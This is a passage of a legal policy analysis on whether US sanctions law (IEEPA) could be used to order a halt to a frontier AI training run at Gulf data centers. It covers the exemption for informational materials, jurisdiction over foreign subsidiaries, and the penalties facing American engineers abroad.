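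Even a company that won in court could wait a long time for relief. The trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the lower courts paused their own rulings, and the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided the case in February 2026. A training run halted for nine months would probably be obsolete.

### The exemption for information

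IEEPA bars the president from regulating, "directly or indirectly", either personal communications that transfer nothing of value or the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as publications, films, photographs and news feeds. Congress added the second exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988. Treasury read it narrowly, so Congress widened it in 1994 to cover information "regardless of format or medium of transmission".

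The exemption became important in 2020, when Trump tried to ban TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. He relied on an emergency he had declared in 2019 over foreign technology. The Commerce Department then listed five kinds of business dealings to prohibit, including distributing the app through app stores and providing internet hosting for it.

On September 27, 2020, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban on TikTok hours before it was due to start. Lawfare notes that he took the government's security concerns seriously, including those about China's intelligence laws. But he concluded that IEEPA's plain terms didn't allow the ban, even if it affected information only indirectly.

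Three people who made TikTok videos, including the comedian Douglas Marland, brought their own case, *Marland v. Trump*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The government argued that it was regulating only dealings between businesses. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone rejected that argument because preventing businesses from supporting the app would stop users from exchanging videos. She called the protected area an "IEEPA-free zone", a phrase Jeydel and Egan (2021) used in their title, *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* She also rejected the government's claim that courts could not review such emergency actions at all, according to *Another Court Rejects Trump’s Censorial Anti-TikTok EO* on Eric Goldman's blog.

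Nichols blocked the remaining bans, including the one on hosting, on December 7. According to Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*, he looked at the president's order and the Commerce Department's memorandum to determine what the government was really trying to control. He also refused to create an exception for cyber-espionage. The government appealed, but President Biden withdrew the TikTok order in June 2021, so no appeals court decided whether the two judges were right.

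The hosting ban is the closest of the five to a halt order because it would have cut a company off from data centers it needed. The Delaware company would argue that the Gulf run depends on sending data and code from California and bringing weights back, so stopping the run would indirectly regulate all three. The government would reply that a training cluster, unlike TikTok, doesn't carry videos or anything else from one person to another, so a halt order would regulate the use of machines and leave the company free to send its data wherever it likes.

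The government's reply seems better, but the outcome could depend on how officials explain the order. If the president's stated reason is that the model might tell users how to make a weapon, the company will argue that the order is aimed at information, and will quote Nichols. Citing theft of the weights would raise a similar problem, because stopping theft means controlling where information goes. The safest reason to give would be what the model might do by itself, such as attacking computer networks.

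### Data, code and weights

Whether the materials of a training run count as informational materials depends on which of them the government tries to control.

Training data is the most likely to qualify for IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, because much of it consists of books, articles, photographs and films, which are either listed in the exemption or similar to the works listed there. An order forbidding the company to send a collection of such works to Abu Dhabi would probably be unlawful.

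It is less certain that IEEPA's exemption for information covers code. Federal courts have recognized that source code can be speech, and the words "any information" easily cover it. But some sanctions rules, such as OFAC's for Iran, deny the exemption to software that is subject to the Commerce Department's export regulations. Those regulations normally cover a company's private training code but not published open-source code.

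Model weights are the hardest case. The company would say that weights are numbers in a file and therefore information, which Congress chose to protect in all formats. The government would answer that people read, watch or listen to everything on Congress's list, but nobody reads weights. It would compare them to a digital machine part.

OFAC could also argue that the exemption for informational materials doesn't cover the weights of an unfinished model. Several of its sanctions programs deny the exemption to materials "not fully created and in existence" when a transaction takes place, and weights are still changing during a training run. Critics think this rule conflicts with the 1994 amendment, and after Loper Bright a judge would not have to defer to OFAC's interpretation. If the rule survived, the president could stop a run but might lose the power to block the export of the same weights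 once training ended.

The exemption has an exception for information controlled for export on certain grounds, including nonproliferation. The exception cites two sections of an export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so its present scope is open to argument. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the weights of the most powerful closed models on its control list for the first time, but in May it said it would rescind the rule. A new control of that kind might help the government argue that the exemption does not cover weights.

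### The First Amendment

If no exemption applies, the company could still claim that the order violates its freedom of speech. In September 2020 a federal court in California blocked Trump's IEEPA order against WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, on First Amendment grounds because of its effect on users who relied on the app to communicate.

The government has since won a more important case, over a 2024 law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. The justices assumed the law affected speech but applied a fairly lenient test, because Congress's concern about Chinese access to the data of 170 million users had nothing to do with what anyone said. An order limiting computing power regardless of what the model is about would probably get similar treatment. The test would be much stricter if officials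 objected to the views or knowledge a model would express.

The First Amendment also protects only some of the four sites' operators. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations working abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if they are affiliates of American groups. The Delaware company could therefore bring a First Amendment claim for its branch, but its Gulf subsidiary could not bring one. The company would have to argue that the order restricts its own speech, for instance by stopping its engineers in California from sending code.

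### Earlier orders, and one that wasn't

The best-known attempt to command American companies abroad under IEEPA came on August 23, 2019, after China announced new tariffs. Trump wrote on Twitter that American companies were "hereby ordered" to start looking for an alternative to China immediately. When people questioned his authority, he cited IEEPA, but he never declared an emergency for this purpose or issued a formal order, so the post had no legal force. He could have tried to prohibit new investment in China. Requiring companies to look for alternatives would have been harder to defend, because considering whether to leave a country is not a dealing in foreign property.

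Three executive orders are more useful precedents. One is Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued in May 2019 and which declared the emergency behind the TikTok ban. It covers the "acquisition or use in the United States" of technology from companies controlled by foreign adversaries. In 2024, the Commerce Department used the resulting rules to ban the sale of antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Like a halt order at a leased site, the order would restrict Americans' use of a foreign supplier's technology, but it applies only inside the United States.

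Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to check who their foreign customers were, so that hackers couldn't rent American servers anonymously. The rules that the department proposed in January 2024 would also have required reports when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. They did not take effect under Biden, but the department evidently thought that IEEPA covers a contract to rent computers for AI training when one party is foreign. The statute also applies when the foreign party is the landlord instead of the customer, as at a leased site in the Gulf.

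In the most recent order, on August 26, 2026, Trump declared an emergency over foreign-made power grid equipment that could contain hidden remote access. It is Executive Order 14421 in the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), but 14420 in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes it as a broader version of an order from Trump's first term.

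A halt order could copy much of the power-equipment order. That order identifies foreign supply as the source of the threat, even though the equipment is in the United States. It treats a foreign company's interest in a supply contract as a sufficient property interest. It lets the energy secretary approve otherwise banned dealings if the parties accept safeguards, and require utilities to disconnect or remove equipment they have already installed.

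The power over installed equipment may be vulnerable to legal challenge. A transformer that a Texas utility bought outright years ago belongs to the utility, and the clause on installed equipment doesn't repeat the requirement of a foreign interest. The secretary would have to find such an interest, perhaps in a maintenance contract. If courts accepted an interest that slight, the president could use the same argument against chips that the Delaware company owns at its branch site but a foreign firm services.

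The order also has features that a halt order could not copy. It applies only to the American grid and targets suppliers controlled by governments that are under US arms embargoes or sanctions, or whose conduct the secretary finds harmful to national security. The Emirates are an American partner, and US officials encouraged companies to build there. To use the order as a model for halting work at a Gulf data center, a president would have to explain why a site that his own government had promoted was now an extraordinary foreign threat.

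## When do US sanctions bind foreign companies owned by Americans?

Most US sanctions bind an American company's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. A halt order under IEEPA that followed this practice would cover the Delaware company's branch site in the Gulf. If a locally incorporated subsidiary owned the chips and had its own local engineers, it could lawfully continue the training run. The government has sometimes extended sanctions to foreign companies that Americans own or control, most notably for Cuba and Iran, and a halt order could do the same. The argument that IEEPA allows this is reasonable but untested.

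### The usual rule

Sanctions rules usually bind "US persons". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) define the term as US citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American engineer in Abu Dhabi is therefore a US person, and so is an Emirati on a business trip to California. An Emirati company is not a US person, even if its only shareholder is a Delaware company.

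According to the law firm Steptoe's note *Under Congressional Mandate, OFAC Asserts Jurisdiction Under North Korea Sanctions Regulations*, extending sanctions to foreign subsidiaries has been one of the most controversial features of American sanctions, mainly because other governments object. Brad Brooks-Rubin, a former State Department sanctions official, told congressional staff in December 2024 that sanctions are not directly enforceable against foreign subsidiaries. But *IEEPA and Its Limits*, Brookings' summary of the meeting, also records a theory that any dollar payment falls under US jurisdiction because it passes through American banks. Brooks-Rubin thought this went too far and might discourage people from using the dollar. A Gulf subsidiary could avoid this risk on its electricity bill by paying in dirhams.

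Sanctions still bind the American parent and any American staff, and the rules on facilitation forbid them to help the subsidiary do what they couldn't do themselves. The parent would have to stop sending money and code. A subsidiary with its own engineers and income and a copy of the weights might not need either.

### Cuba

The Cuba program has the broadest ownership rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' definition, *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985), includes any company, "wherever organized or doing business", that American citizens, residents or companies own or control. A German company with an American parent therefore has to obey the Cuba embargo in Germany.

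OFAC has enforced the Cuba sanctions directly against a foreign company owned by Americans. In 2012 Illinois Tool Works, an American manufacturer, bought AppliChem, a German maker of laboratory chemicals that had customers in Cuba. AppliChem kept selling to them, and in 2019 OFAC fined it about $5.5 million for 304 violations.

A president couldn't use the Trading with the Enemy Act, the basis for the Cuba rules, to order a halt to AI training, because since 1977 it has allowed new programs only in declared wars. *Trading with the Enemy Act* (1977), the House Committee on International Relations' report on the bill that became IEEPA, explains that the aim was to "grandfather" existing programs. The Cuba embargo is the only major grandfathered program left.

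### How Congress extended the Iran sanctions

Until 2012 most of the Iran sanctions followed the usual rule and did not bind foreign companies owned by Americans. In the early 2000s Halliburton, the Texas oil-services company, did business in Iran through a subsidiary registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Dubai, and maintained that this was legal. The main exception came in 2010, when Congress told the Treasury to bar foreign companies that American banks own or control from dealing with Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

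In August 2012 Congress required the president to extend Iran sanctions to foreign entities that a US person owns or controls. Section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act, codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, gave him 60 days to prohibit these entities from knowingly doing any business with Iran that IEEPA sanctions would forbid to a US person. If a foreign entity breaks the rule, its American owner is liable for the civil penalty. According to Crowell & Moring's *Are You At Risk Under Dramatic Expansion of U.S. Sanctions*, section 218 "reverses long-standing U.S. practice".

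*Executive Order 13628* (Obama, 2012) carried out the instruction on October 9, the last of the 60 days. OFAC added the ownership rule to its Iran regulations in December. Parent companies could avoid penalties by selling the subsidiary, or ending their business with it, by February 6, 2013.

The executive branch can also loosen the rule without Congress. After the nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016, OFAC issued a license that let American-owned foreign companies do most kinds of business in Iran, while their American parents remained largely barred. The Trump administration revoked the license in 2018.

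### Companies that belong to American banks

Congress required a narrower ownership rule for North Korea in the defense policy act for fiscal year 2020. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibitions on persons owned or controlled by U.S. financial institutions* (2020) bars foreign companies that American financial institutions own or control from knowingly dealing with the North Korean government or with certain people on OFAC's sanctions list. The financial institution pays the penalty for a violation.

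The North Korea rule could affect a data center, though not because of what it trains. "Financial institution" includes American investment companies, and Steptoe thinks the rule applies even to non-financial businesses that those companies own. On that reading, a Gulf data center company controlled by an American investment firm is barred from renting chips to a listed North Korean buyer. The rule would not bind the same business if an American software company owned it.

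### Would IEEPA alone have been enough?

Section 218 and the North Korea rule both came from new acts of Congress. To order a halt, the president would probably have only IEEPA to rely on, so it matters whether he could have issued such rules without Congress's instructions.

IEEPA covers people and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" but doesn't define the phrase. Congress took it from the Trading with the Enemy Act, which by 1977 the Treasury had long applied to foreign subsidiaries. The House Committee on International Relations knew this, since its report described rules then in force that barred any "person within the United States" from buying strategic goods abroad for communist countries, and noted that the definition included foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The committee narrowed other parts of the old law but kept the jurisdiction phrase. Government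 lawyers would argue that Congress also kept the phrase's established meaning.

They could also show that presidents read IEEPA this way from the start:

- In 1979 President Carter froze Iranian assets after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, which was the first use of IEEPA. For the freeze, the Code of Federal Regulations (1979) defined people subject to US jurisdiction almost exactly as the Cuba rules do, including foreign companies under American ownership or control.
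- Carter's trade ban on Iran in April 1980 exempted most foreign companies. But the text of the National Archives' *Executive Order 12205* (1980) describes the exempt companies as persons "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". It also didn't exempt foreign banks.
- In April 1988, during the confrontation with General Manuel Noriega, an order by President Reagan (1988) barred companies organized in Panama from paying the Noriega regime if a US person owned or controlled them. They had to send the money to an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

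The Panama order is the best precedent for a halt order at a subsidiary site. It relied on IEEPA without a special act of Congress, and it governed what local companies could do with their own money in their own country. A White House statement issued the same day, published by the Reagan Library (1988), lists "U.S. branches and subsidiaries" in Panama among those the order bound.

The company could answer that Title III of the 1977 legislation moved the power over foreign subsidiaries' exports of non-American goods from the Trading with the Enemy Act to the Export Administration Act, the main export-control law of the time. This suggests that Congress thought the power belonged in ordinary export law, with its own procedures. But the government has a decent reply. *The Strange New World of United States Export Controls* (Harris and Bialos, 1985) shows that Congress expected presidents to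 use IEEPA to keep the export regulations in force whenever the Export Administration Act lapsed, as Reagan did in 1983 and 1984. If those regulations could cover subsidiaries, IEEPA had to be able to cover them too.

The company would also argue that Congress wouldn't have needed section 218 if the president already had the power. But the section orders the president to act, and Congress may have passed it because presidents weren't using a power they had. Obama's order cites both IEEPA and the act containing section 218, so it doesn't settle whether IEEPA alone gave him the power.

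The historical evidence favors the government. In the tariff case, Trump could not cite an earlier president who had used IEEPA to impose tariffs, but two presidents used it to cover American-owned foreign companies within eleven years of its passage. However, a modern court would also apply the Charming Betsy canon and the presumption against extraterritoriality, and both favor reading IEEPA not to cover the foreign subsidiary.

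The precedents also differ from a halt order in two ways. First, Reagan acted in cooperation with Panama's ousted president, Eric Arturo Delvalle, whom the United States still recognized, whereas the Emirates might well object to a halt order. Second, all of these rules cut companies off from a hostile foreign regime, while a halt order would bar a subsidiary from using its own machines for its own purposes.

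Even if the president can bind the subsidiary under IEEPA alone, the parent may not be automatically liable when the subsidiary disobeys. IEEPA penalizes a person who violates an order or causes a violation. Section 218 also extends the civil penalty to the owner, and Congress would probably not have written that if IEEPA already did so. Without a similar provision, the government would probably have to prove that the parent itself did something wrong, or try to collect from the subsidiary.

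### What counts as ownership or control

Under OFAC's Iran regulations, a US person owns or controls a foreign entity if any of these is true:

- It holds at least 50 percent of the equity, by vote or by value.
- It holds a majority of the seats on the board.
- It "otherwise controls the actions, policies, or personnel decisions" of the entity.

The Delaware company's position would depend on its stake in the Gulf company and its seats on the board:

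| Delaware company's stake | With a board majority | Without a board majority |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | Covered | Covered because of its shares |
| 50 percent | Covered | Covered by OFAC's regulation, but covered by section 218 only if it has control in some other way |
| 30 percent | Covered because of its board seats | Covered only if it has control in some other way |

The act and the regulation differ on companies that are exactly half American-owned. Section 218 requires "more than 50 percent" of the equity, while OFAC's regulation requires "50 percent or greater". If the American side has no other form of control, the regulation therefore covers an evenly split joint venture that Congress didn't tell the president to cover. OFAC would have to defend that part of the regulation under IEEPA.

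A 30 percent shareholder without a board majority could have control through a contract, such as one letting it appoint the managers, approve the budget and choose which customers get the chips. Steptoe notes that a minority stake can amount to control if it comes with rights to appoint executives or directors. A right to veto a sale of the building would probably not be enough. Because ownership is measured "by vote or value", the Delaware company would also own the Gulf company for this purpose if it had only 30 percent of the votes but its preferred shares were worth half of the equity.

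Several American investors might together own most of a Gulf company although none of them owns half. The Iran regulation refers to what "the United States person" holds, in the singular, so two investors' stakes of 30 percent probably can't be added together to establish ownership. The Cuba definition refers to "persons" and seems to allow adding them.

### The other 50 percent rule

A different 50 percent rule determines whose property is frozen. If blocked persons, meaning people or companies whose property OFAC has frozen, together own at least half of a company, OFAC treats that company as blocked too, even if it isn't on any list. The rule counts only ownership, so a blocked person who controls a company through a 30 percent stake doesn't make it blocked.

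The Iran ownership rule determines which companies must obey the sanctions, while the rule for blocked persons determines whom others may not deal with. The two rules could lead to opposite results at the joint-venture site. The Delaware company's 40 percent stake doesn't make the joint company American-owned. But if OFAC blocked the host state's fund, which owns the other 60 percent, the joint company would also be blocked, and every US person would have to stop working for it and supplying it. That might halt the training run, but it would mean imposing sanctions on a partner government's investment fund.

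### What parents have paid

American parent companies have paid very different sums for their subsidiaries' business with Iran. In the largest of the well-known cases, Berkshire Hathaway agreed in October 2020 to pay about $4.1 million over sales by Iscar Turkey, a cutting-tool company it indirectly owned. Between 2012 and 2016, Iscar Turkey sold about $383,000 worth of tools to Turkish distributors, knowing that they would go to Iran. Its employees hid the sales from Berkshire with private email accounts and false invoices. Berkshire reported the violations itself.

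In 2019 Kollmorgen, a Virginia maker of motion-control equipment, settled with OFAC for only $13,381. After buying control of a Turkish company, Elsim, in 2013, Kollmorgen had trained Elsim's staff on sanctions and told them to stop dealing with Iran. But Elsim's management sent technicians to service machines in Iran and had them record the trips as vacation. OFAC gave Kollmorgen credit for its precautions and put the Elsim manager it held responsible on a sanctions list. If the US ordered a halt to AI training, OFAC could also list a local manager who restarted a training run against the parent company's instructions.

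In another case, the parent company took much weaker precautions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Sanctions Violations Yield Penalty for U.S. Company* reports that the parent agreed to pay $60,764 after its subsidiary sent weighing equipment from Italy to Iran through a distributor in the Emirates. The parent had notified the subsidiary's general manager that such sales were prohibited, but had not explained the ban or translated the notice.

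Penalties on this scale wouldn't stop a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. But IEEPA also lets the government fine violators up to twice the value of the transaction. If officials valued a run at $400 million, the parent could be fined up to $800 million for a single violation of a halt order.

### A rule that counts training operations

One IEEPA rule already limits what American companies may do based on the amount of computing used to train an AI model. The Treasury's outbound investment rule (31 CFR part 850) took effect on January 2, 2025, under an emergency President Biden declared in 2023. It restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI.

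Under the rule, a US person may not invest in a Chinese developer of an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Below those limits, the investor must notify the Treasury if the model used more than 10²³ operations. The rule also bans investments in AI for certain military or mass-surveillance purposes, regardless of how much computing is used. It restricts who can fund a training run, but the run can still go ahead with other money.

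The Treasury's outbound investment rule offers a useful alternative to the Iran rule's treatment of subsidiaries. It requires a US person to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent its controlled foreign entities from making investments that it couldn't make itself, but the Treasury didn't claim authority over the foreign entities. If the Delaware company's Emirati subsidiary wanted to buy a stake in a Beijing developer above the threshold, the Delaware company would have to try to stop it, for instance by using its votes, its agreements with the subsidiary and its internal controls. The Treasury would judge the parent by its efforts. Under the Iran rule, the parent is liable even if it did everything it could, though OFAC may then reduce the penalty.

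Under the investment rule, control usually means holding more than half of the votes or of the board's voting power, so the rule does not cover an evenly split joint venture, although the Iran regulation would.

Congress then made the program permanent in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the defense policy act that Trump signed in December 2025. The act extends the restrictions to more countries, including Russia and Iran, and to more technologies, including supercomputing. It gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations, and the existing rule remains in force until they replace it.

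In a dispute over a halt order, the government could point out that Congress kept the program Biden created under IEEPA and never suggested that he had misused the statute. Companies could respond that Congress again wrote a specific law for American companies' activities abroad, as it had for Iran and North Korea. Congress also put the new law in the Defense Production Act, which is odd given that Act's territorial clause. That placement doesn't help the government use the older parts of the Act abroad, because the new title expressly restricts foreign investments, while Title I mentions no foreign site.

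### An ownership clause for a halt order

A president who wanted to include subsidiaries could adapt the Iran rule and order:

> No United States person, and no entity established outside the United States that a United States person owns or controls, may train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

The first four words alone would cover the branch site, because the branch is part of the Delaware company. The ownership clause would add the subsidiary site. It would also cover a local company with a majority of Emirati directors, as long as the Delaware company held at least half of the shares.

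An order limited to foreign companies that Americans own or control would miss a joint-venture site owned mostly by a foreign state's fund, unless a contract gave control to the American shareholder, a Delaware company. The president could lower the ownership threshold to 25 percent, but the order would then claim authority over a company that belongs mostly to a foreign state. The Delaware company couldn't outvote the fund, so a penalty would punish it for something it couldn't prevent. Requiring it to take all reasonable steps to stop a training run would be fairer and easier to defend in court, but wouldn't stop the run if the fund wanted it to continue.

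The clause wouldn't cover the landlord at a leased site, because a tenant that rents most of a company's chips and decides what they compute doesn't own the company or make its corporate decisions. Stargate UAE could be a harder case. If a separate local company ran the cluster there, and OpenAI or Oracle chose its managers and approved its spending, OFAC might find that the American company controlled the local one without owning any shares.

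A halt order modeled on section 218 should leave out the option to sell. Congress gave parent companies about six months to avoid penalties by selling their subsidiaries, which made sense when the aim was to get Americans out of business with Iran. In a halt order, the same option would let the Delaware company sell its Gulf subsidiary to an Emirati buyer, along with the chips, staff and saved weights. The ownership clause would no longer apply, and the buyer could finish the training run. The president would therefore also need to prohibit the sale. IEEPA gives him a firmer basis for that than for the ownership clause, because the seller is an American company and the law expressly covers transfers of property in which a foreign national has an interest.

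## What would US citizens working at a foreign site risk?

An American engineer who kept a halted training run going in the Gulf could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanctions rules apply to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, so a halt order could bind Americans employed by a foreign subsidiary or landlord even if it left out the subsidiary or couldn't bind the landlord.

### A rule that follows the person

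The Iran regulations' definition of a US person, in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes no exception for Americans who have lived abroad for decades, hold a second passport or work for a foreign company. Several of the prohibitions apply to US persons "wherever located". An Indian engineer with a green card is a US person even in Abu Dhabi, while one with only a work visa is a US person only while in the United States.

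An American's job can also supply the foreign property interest that IEEPA requires. The regulations define property to include "services of any nature whatsoever", so an employment contract with a Gulf company is property in which a foreign national has an interest. That covers an American who works for the subsidiary, the joint company or the landlord. The engineers at the branch site work for the Delaware company, so to bind them the government would have to rely on another foreign interest, such as the local electricity contract.

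### What counts as helping

If a halt order said only that no US person may train a large model, an American engineer at the subsidiary site could argue that the Emirati company was training the model and that he merely worked there. Sanctions rules close this gap by also banning facilitation. Under section 560.208 of the Iran rules, a US person may not "approve, finance, facilitate, or guarantee any transaction by a foreign person" if the transaction would be illegal for an American. According to *OFAC Note Implicit "Facilitation" Prohibitions*, a commentary in a compliance database, every IEEPA embargo in force in April 2024 explicitly banned facilitation, though the North Korean and Syrian bans seemed to cover fewer transactions.

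Other sections of the Iran rules forbid related kinds of help. A halt order could adapt all of them:

| What the Iran rules forbid a US person to do | What that might mean during a halted run |
|---|---|
| Approve a foreign person's transaction | Sign the subsidiary's budget for the run |
| Finance or guarantee it | Lend the subsidiary money or guarantee its electricity bill |
| Supply services from anywhere in the world | Restart a crashed job, or tell a colleague how to |
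| Release technology or software, knowing where it will end up | Give the training code to the landlord's staff |
| Refer business that the US person would have to refuse | Pass the work to a foreign contractor |
| Change procedures so that a transaction no longer needs an American's approval | Transfer an American manager's powers to an Emirati deputy |

Some work connected to a forbidden transaction is legal. OFAC's former rules for Sudan did not prohibit purely clerical or reporting work, so an American parent company could report on its subsidiary's Sudanese trade but could not finance or insure it. Under similar wording, an American accountant could probably record the data center's electricity use but not approve the payments.

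### Keeping Americans out of it

Companies with multinational staff usually deal with these rules through recusal, meaning the Americans take no part in business that sanctions forbid them to do. A typical policy tells them not to negotiate, approve or advise on it, keeps them out of the relevant meetings and emails, and gives the decisions to colleagues who are not US persons. Those colleagues can lawfully continue the business as long as the sanctions don't bind the company itself.

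Recusal works best when a company sets it up before any particular deal arises. Under section 560.417, an American facilitates a transaction if he changes a foreign affiliate's procedures so that the transaction no longer needs his approval. When OFAC licensed American-owned foreign companies to do business in Iran in 2016, it also gave their American parents permission, which they evidently needed, to change their procedures for that purpose.

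This makes recusal awkward for a training run already under way. An American who chose his replacement, explained the cluster and handed over the passwords would be helping the run continue. He would be safest if he stopped working and left the arrangements to others, but that could breach his employment contract under local law. If he also deleted the weights on US government orders, local prosecutors might treat it as damage to someone else's data.

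### Fines and prison

Section 1705 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to violate an IEEPA order, to attempt or conspire to violate it, or to cause a violation. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $377,700 as of August 2026. A willful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

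Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine an engineer who had never heard of the halt order, though it would normally consider his ignorance when setting the amount. The main limit is that people must have fair notice of what a rule forbids. In 2019 a federal court in Texas threw out a $2 million fine against Exxon because OFAC had not made clear that the company could not sign contracts with a sanctioned Russian executive who was acting for his unsanctioned employer. An engineer could make the same argument if a halt order didn't say whether "training" included work such as repairing a cooling pump.

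For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the violation was willful. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, though he need not have known which law it broke. The government could make this knowledge much easier to prove by sending a copy of the order to every American on the project.

The size of a civil fine would depend on what OFAC treated as the transaction. If it chose an engineer's $600,000 annual contract, the maximum would be $1.2 million. If it treated each restart of the training job as a separate violation, the total could rise quickly. Fines on individuals have been much smaller than the maximum. In 2023 a former senior executive of Murad, a California skin-care company, paid $175,000 over sales to Iran, and the company paid about $3.3 million. Before imposing a fine, OFAC must send a notice and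 give the person 30 days to respond. The person can challenge the final penalty in federal court.

Waiting abroad for the legal risk to pass is a poor plan, because the government has ten years from the latest date of the violation to bring a civil or criminal case, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal statutes.

### The man who went to Pyongyang

Virgil Griffith's case shows that an American who lives abroad and works for a foreign organization can still be arrested in the US. Griffith, a US citizen, lived in Singapore and worked for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In January 2019 he asked the State Department for permission to speak at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea, and it refused. He got a visa from North Korea's mission in Manhattan and spoke at the conference in Pyongyang that April. Afterwards he reported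 the trip to the US embassy in Singapore, spoke to the FBI several times and handed over his phone. Agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport in November 2019.

Prosecutors charged him with conspiring for fifteen months to provide services to North Korea, so the talk was only part of the case. In 2018 he had texted a colleague that an Ethereum node, a computer that helps run the network, would help North Korea get around sanctions. The U.S. Department of Justice also alleged that after the conference he made plans to help move cryptocurrency between the two Koreas and looked into buying another country's citizenship. Renouncing his US citizenship would not have protected him from prosecution for what he had already done as an American.

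Griffith asked the court to dismiss the charge, arguing that he had received no fee, that his talk contained only information anyone could find on Google, and that IEEPA's exemption for informational materials therefore protected the talk. In *United States of America v. Virgil Griffith*, the trial judge, Castel (2021), rejected the first argument, relying on an appeals court case about money transfers to Iran. He reasoned that a service is useful labor, whether or not anyone pays for it. An American who volunteered to keep a training run going would probably fail with the same argument.

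Castel provisionally accepted OFAC's rule that the informational exemption doesn't cover unfinished material. He also noted that an appeals court, in a case about an engineer who sold chemical-planning software to Iran, had distinguished standard products in wide circulation from "bespoke" ones made for a particular customer. Griffith said he had given a general talk, while the government said he had drawn diagrams on a whiteboard and answered questions. Castel left that dispute to a jury, but Griffith pleaded guilty in September 2021 before a jury could consider it.

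The ruling is therefore weaker authority than it looks. It did not decide whether the talk itself qualified for the exemption, and the judge deferred to OFAC's interpretation, which courts no longer have to do after Loper Bright. But even under a more generous reading of the exemption, data center engineers would have a harder time claiming it than Griffith did, because finding out why a particular cluster keeps crashing is highly customized work.

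Griffith's free-speech argument also failed. Castel assumed that the strictest constitutional test applied and found that the rules passed it, because they targeted one hostile country, exempted existing information, allowed people to apply for a license and punished only willful violations. A halt order could include the last three features, but it would not target a hostile country, since the Emirates are a partner. However, an engineer who repairs machines has a weaker free-speech claim than Griffith, who was giving a talk.

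In April 2022 the judge sentenced Griffith to 63 months in prison and fined him $100,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions Sentenced*. The judge later shortened the prison term to 56 months. Van Voris (2022) reports that Griffith told the court he had "arrogantly and erroneously" thought he knew better than the US authorities, his colleagues and his family, who had all tried to talk him out of the trip. Those warnings and the State Department's refusal would have helped prosecutors prove willfulness. It would be harder to prove against an engineer who had only read about a halt order in the news.

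Government lawyers have since given the exemption more weight when it helped their case. In a Maine lawsuit, American human rights advocates challenged a ban on services to people sanctioned over the International Criminal Court. In the *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the lawyers argued that the plaintiffs had not shown the ban would restrict any of their activities, partly because of the exemption. They also faulted the plaintiffs for not asking OFAC first. An American at a Gulf data center who was unsure whether his job was still legal could ask OFAC too, but he would have to stop work while he waited.

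### Americans in Chinese chip factories

The closest real test began in October 2022, when the United States restricted what Americans could do for advanced chip factories in China. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* calls this part of the new export controls "immense". The restriction rests on export control law, not IEEPA. Export control law expressly lets the government regulate what US persons do abroad in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and certain foreign military and intelligence services. BIS said that work on advanced Chinese chips could contribute to such weapons, and told Americans they now needed a license for it.

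Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. American equipment suppliers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory chip maker Yangtze Memory, which reportedly asked Americans in key technical jobs to leave. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop working on product development. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. It is unclear how many of them left, because the reports describe employers' instructions more often than departures.

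Some Americans had the option of giving up their citizenship instead. Gerald Yin, the founder and chairman of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been a US citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. Engineers under a halt order would have the same option if they wanted to finish a training run, but they would have to renounce their citizenship in front of a US consular officer.

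BIS has since widened the rule in some ways and narrowed it in others. It added Macau in January 2023 and, that October, other countries under US arms embargoes. The current text, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, covers Americans who authorize shipments of certain equipment, deliver it or service it. It excludes clerical work, such as preparing financial documents. The largest exclusion applies to Americans working for companies based in the United States or in a list of mostly allied countries, unless a company from China or another embargoed country owns a majority of the employer. An American at ASML can therefore service a Chinese factory's equipment without a license under this rule, but an American employed by the factory cannot.

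A halt order could not copy that exclusion, because the Americans who matter most at a Gulf site work for a company based in California, and the exclusion would let all of them keep working.

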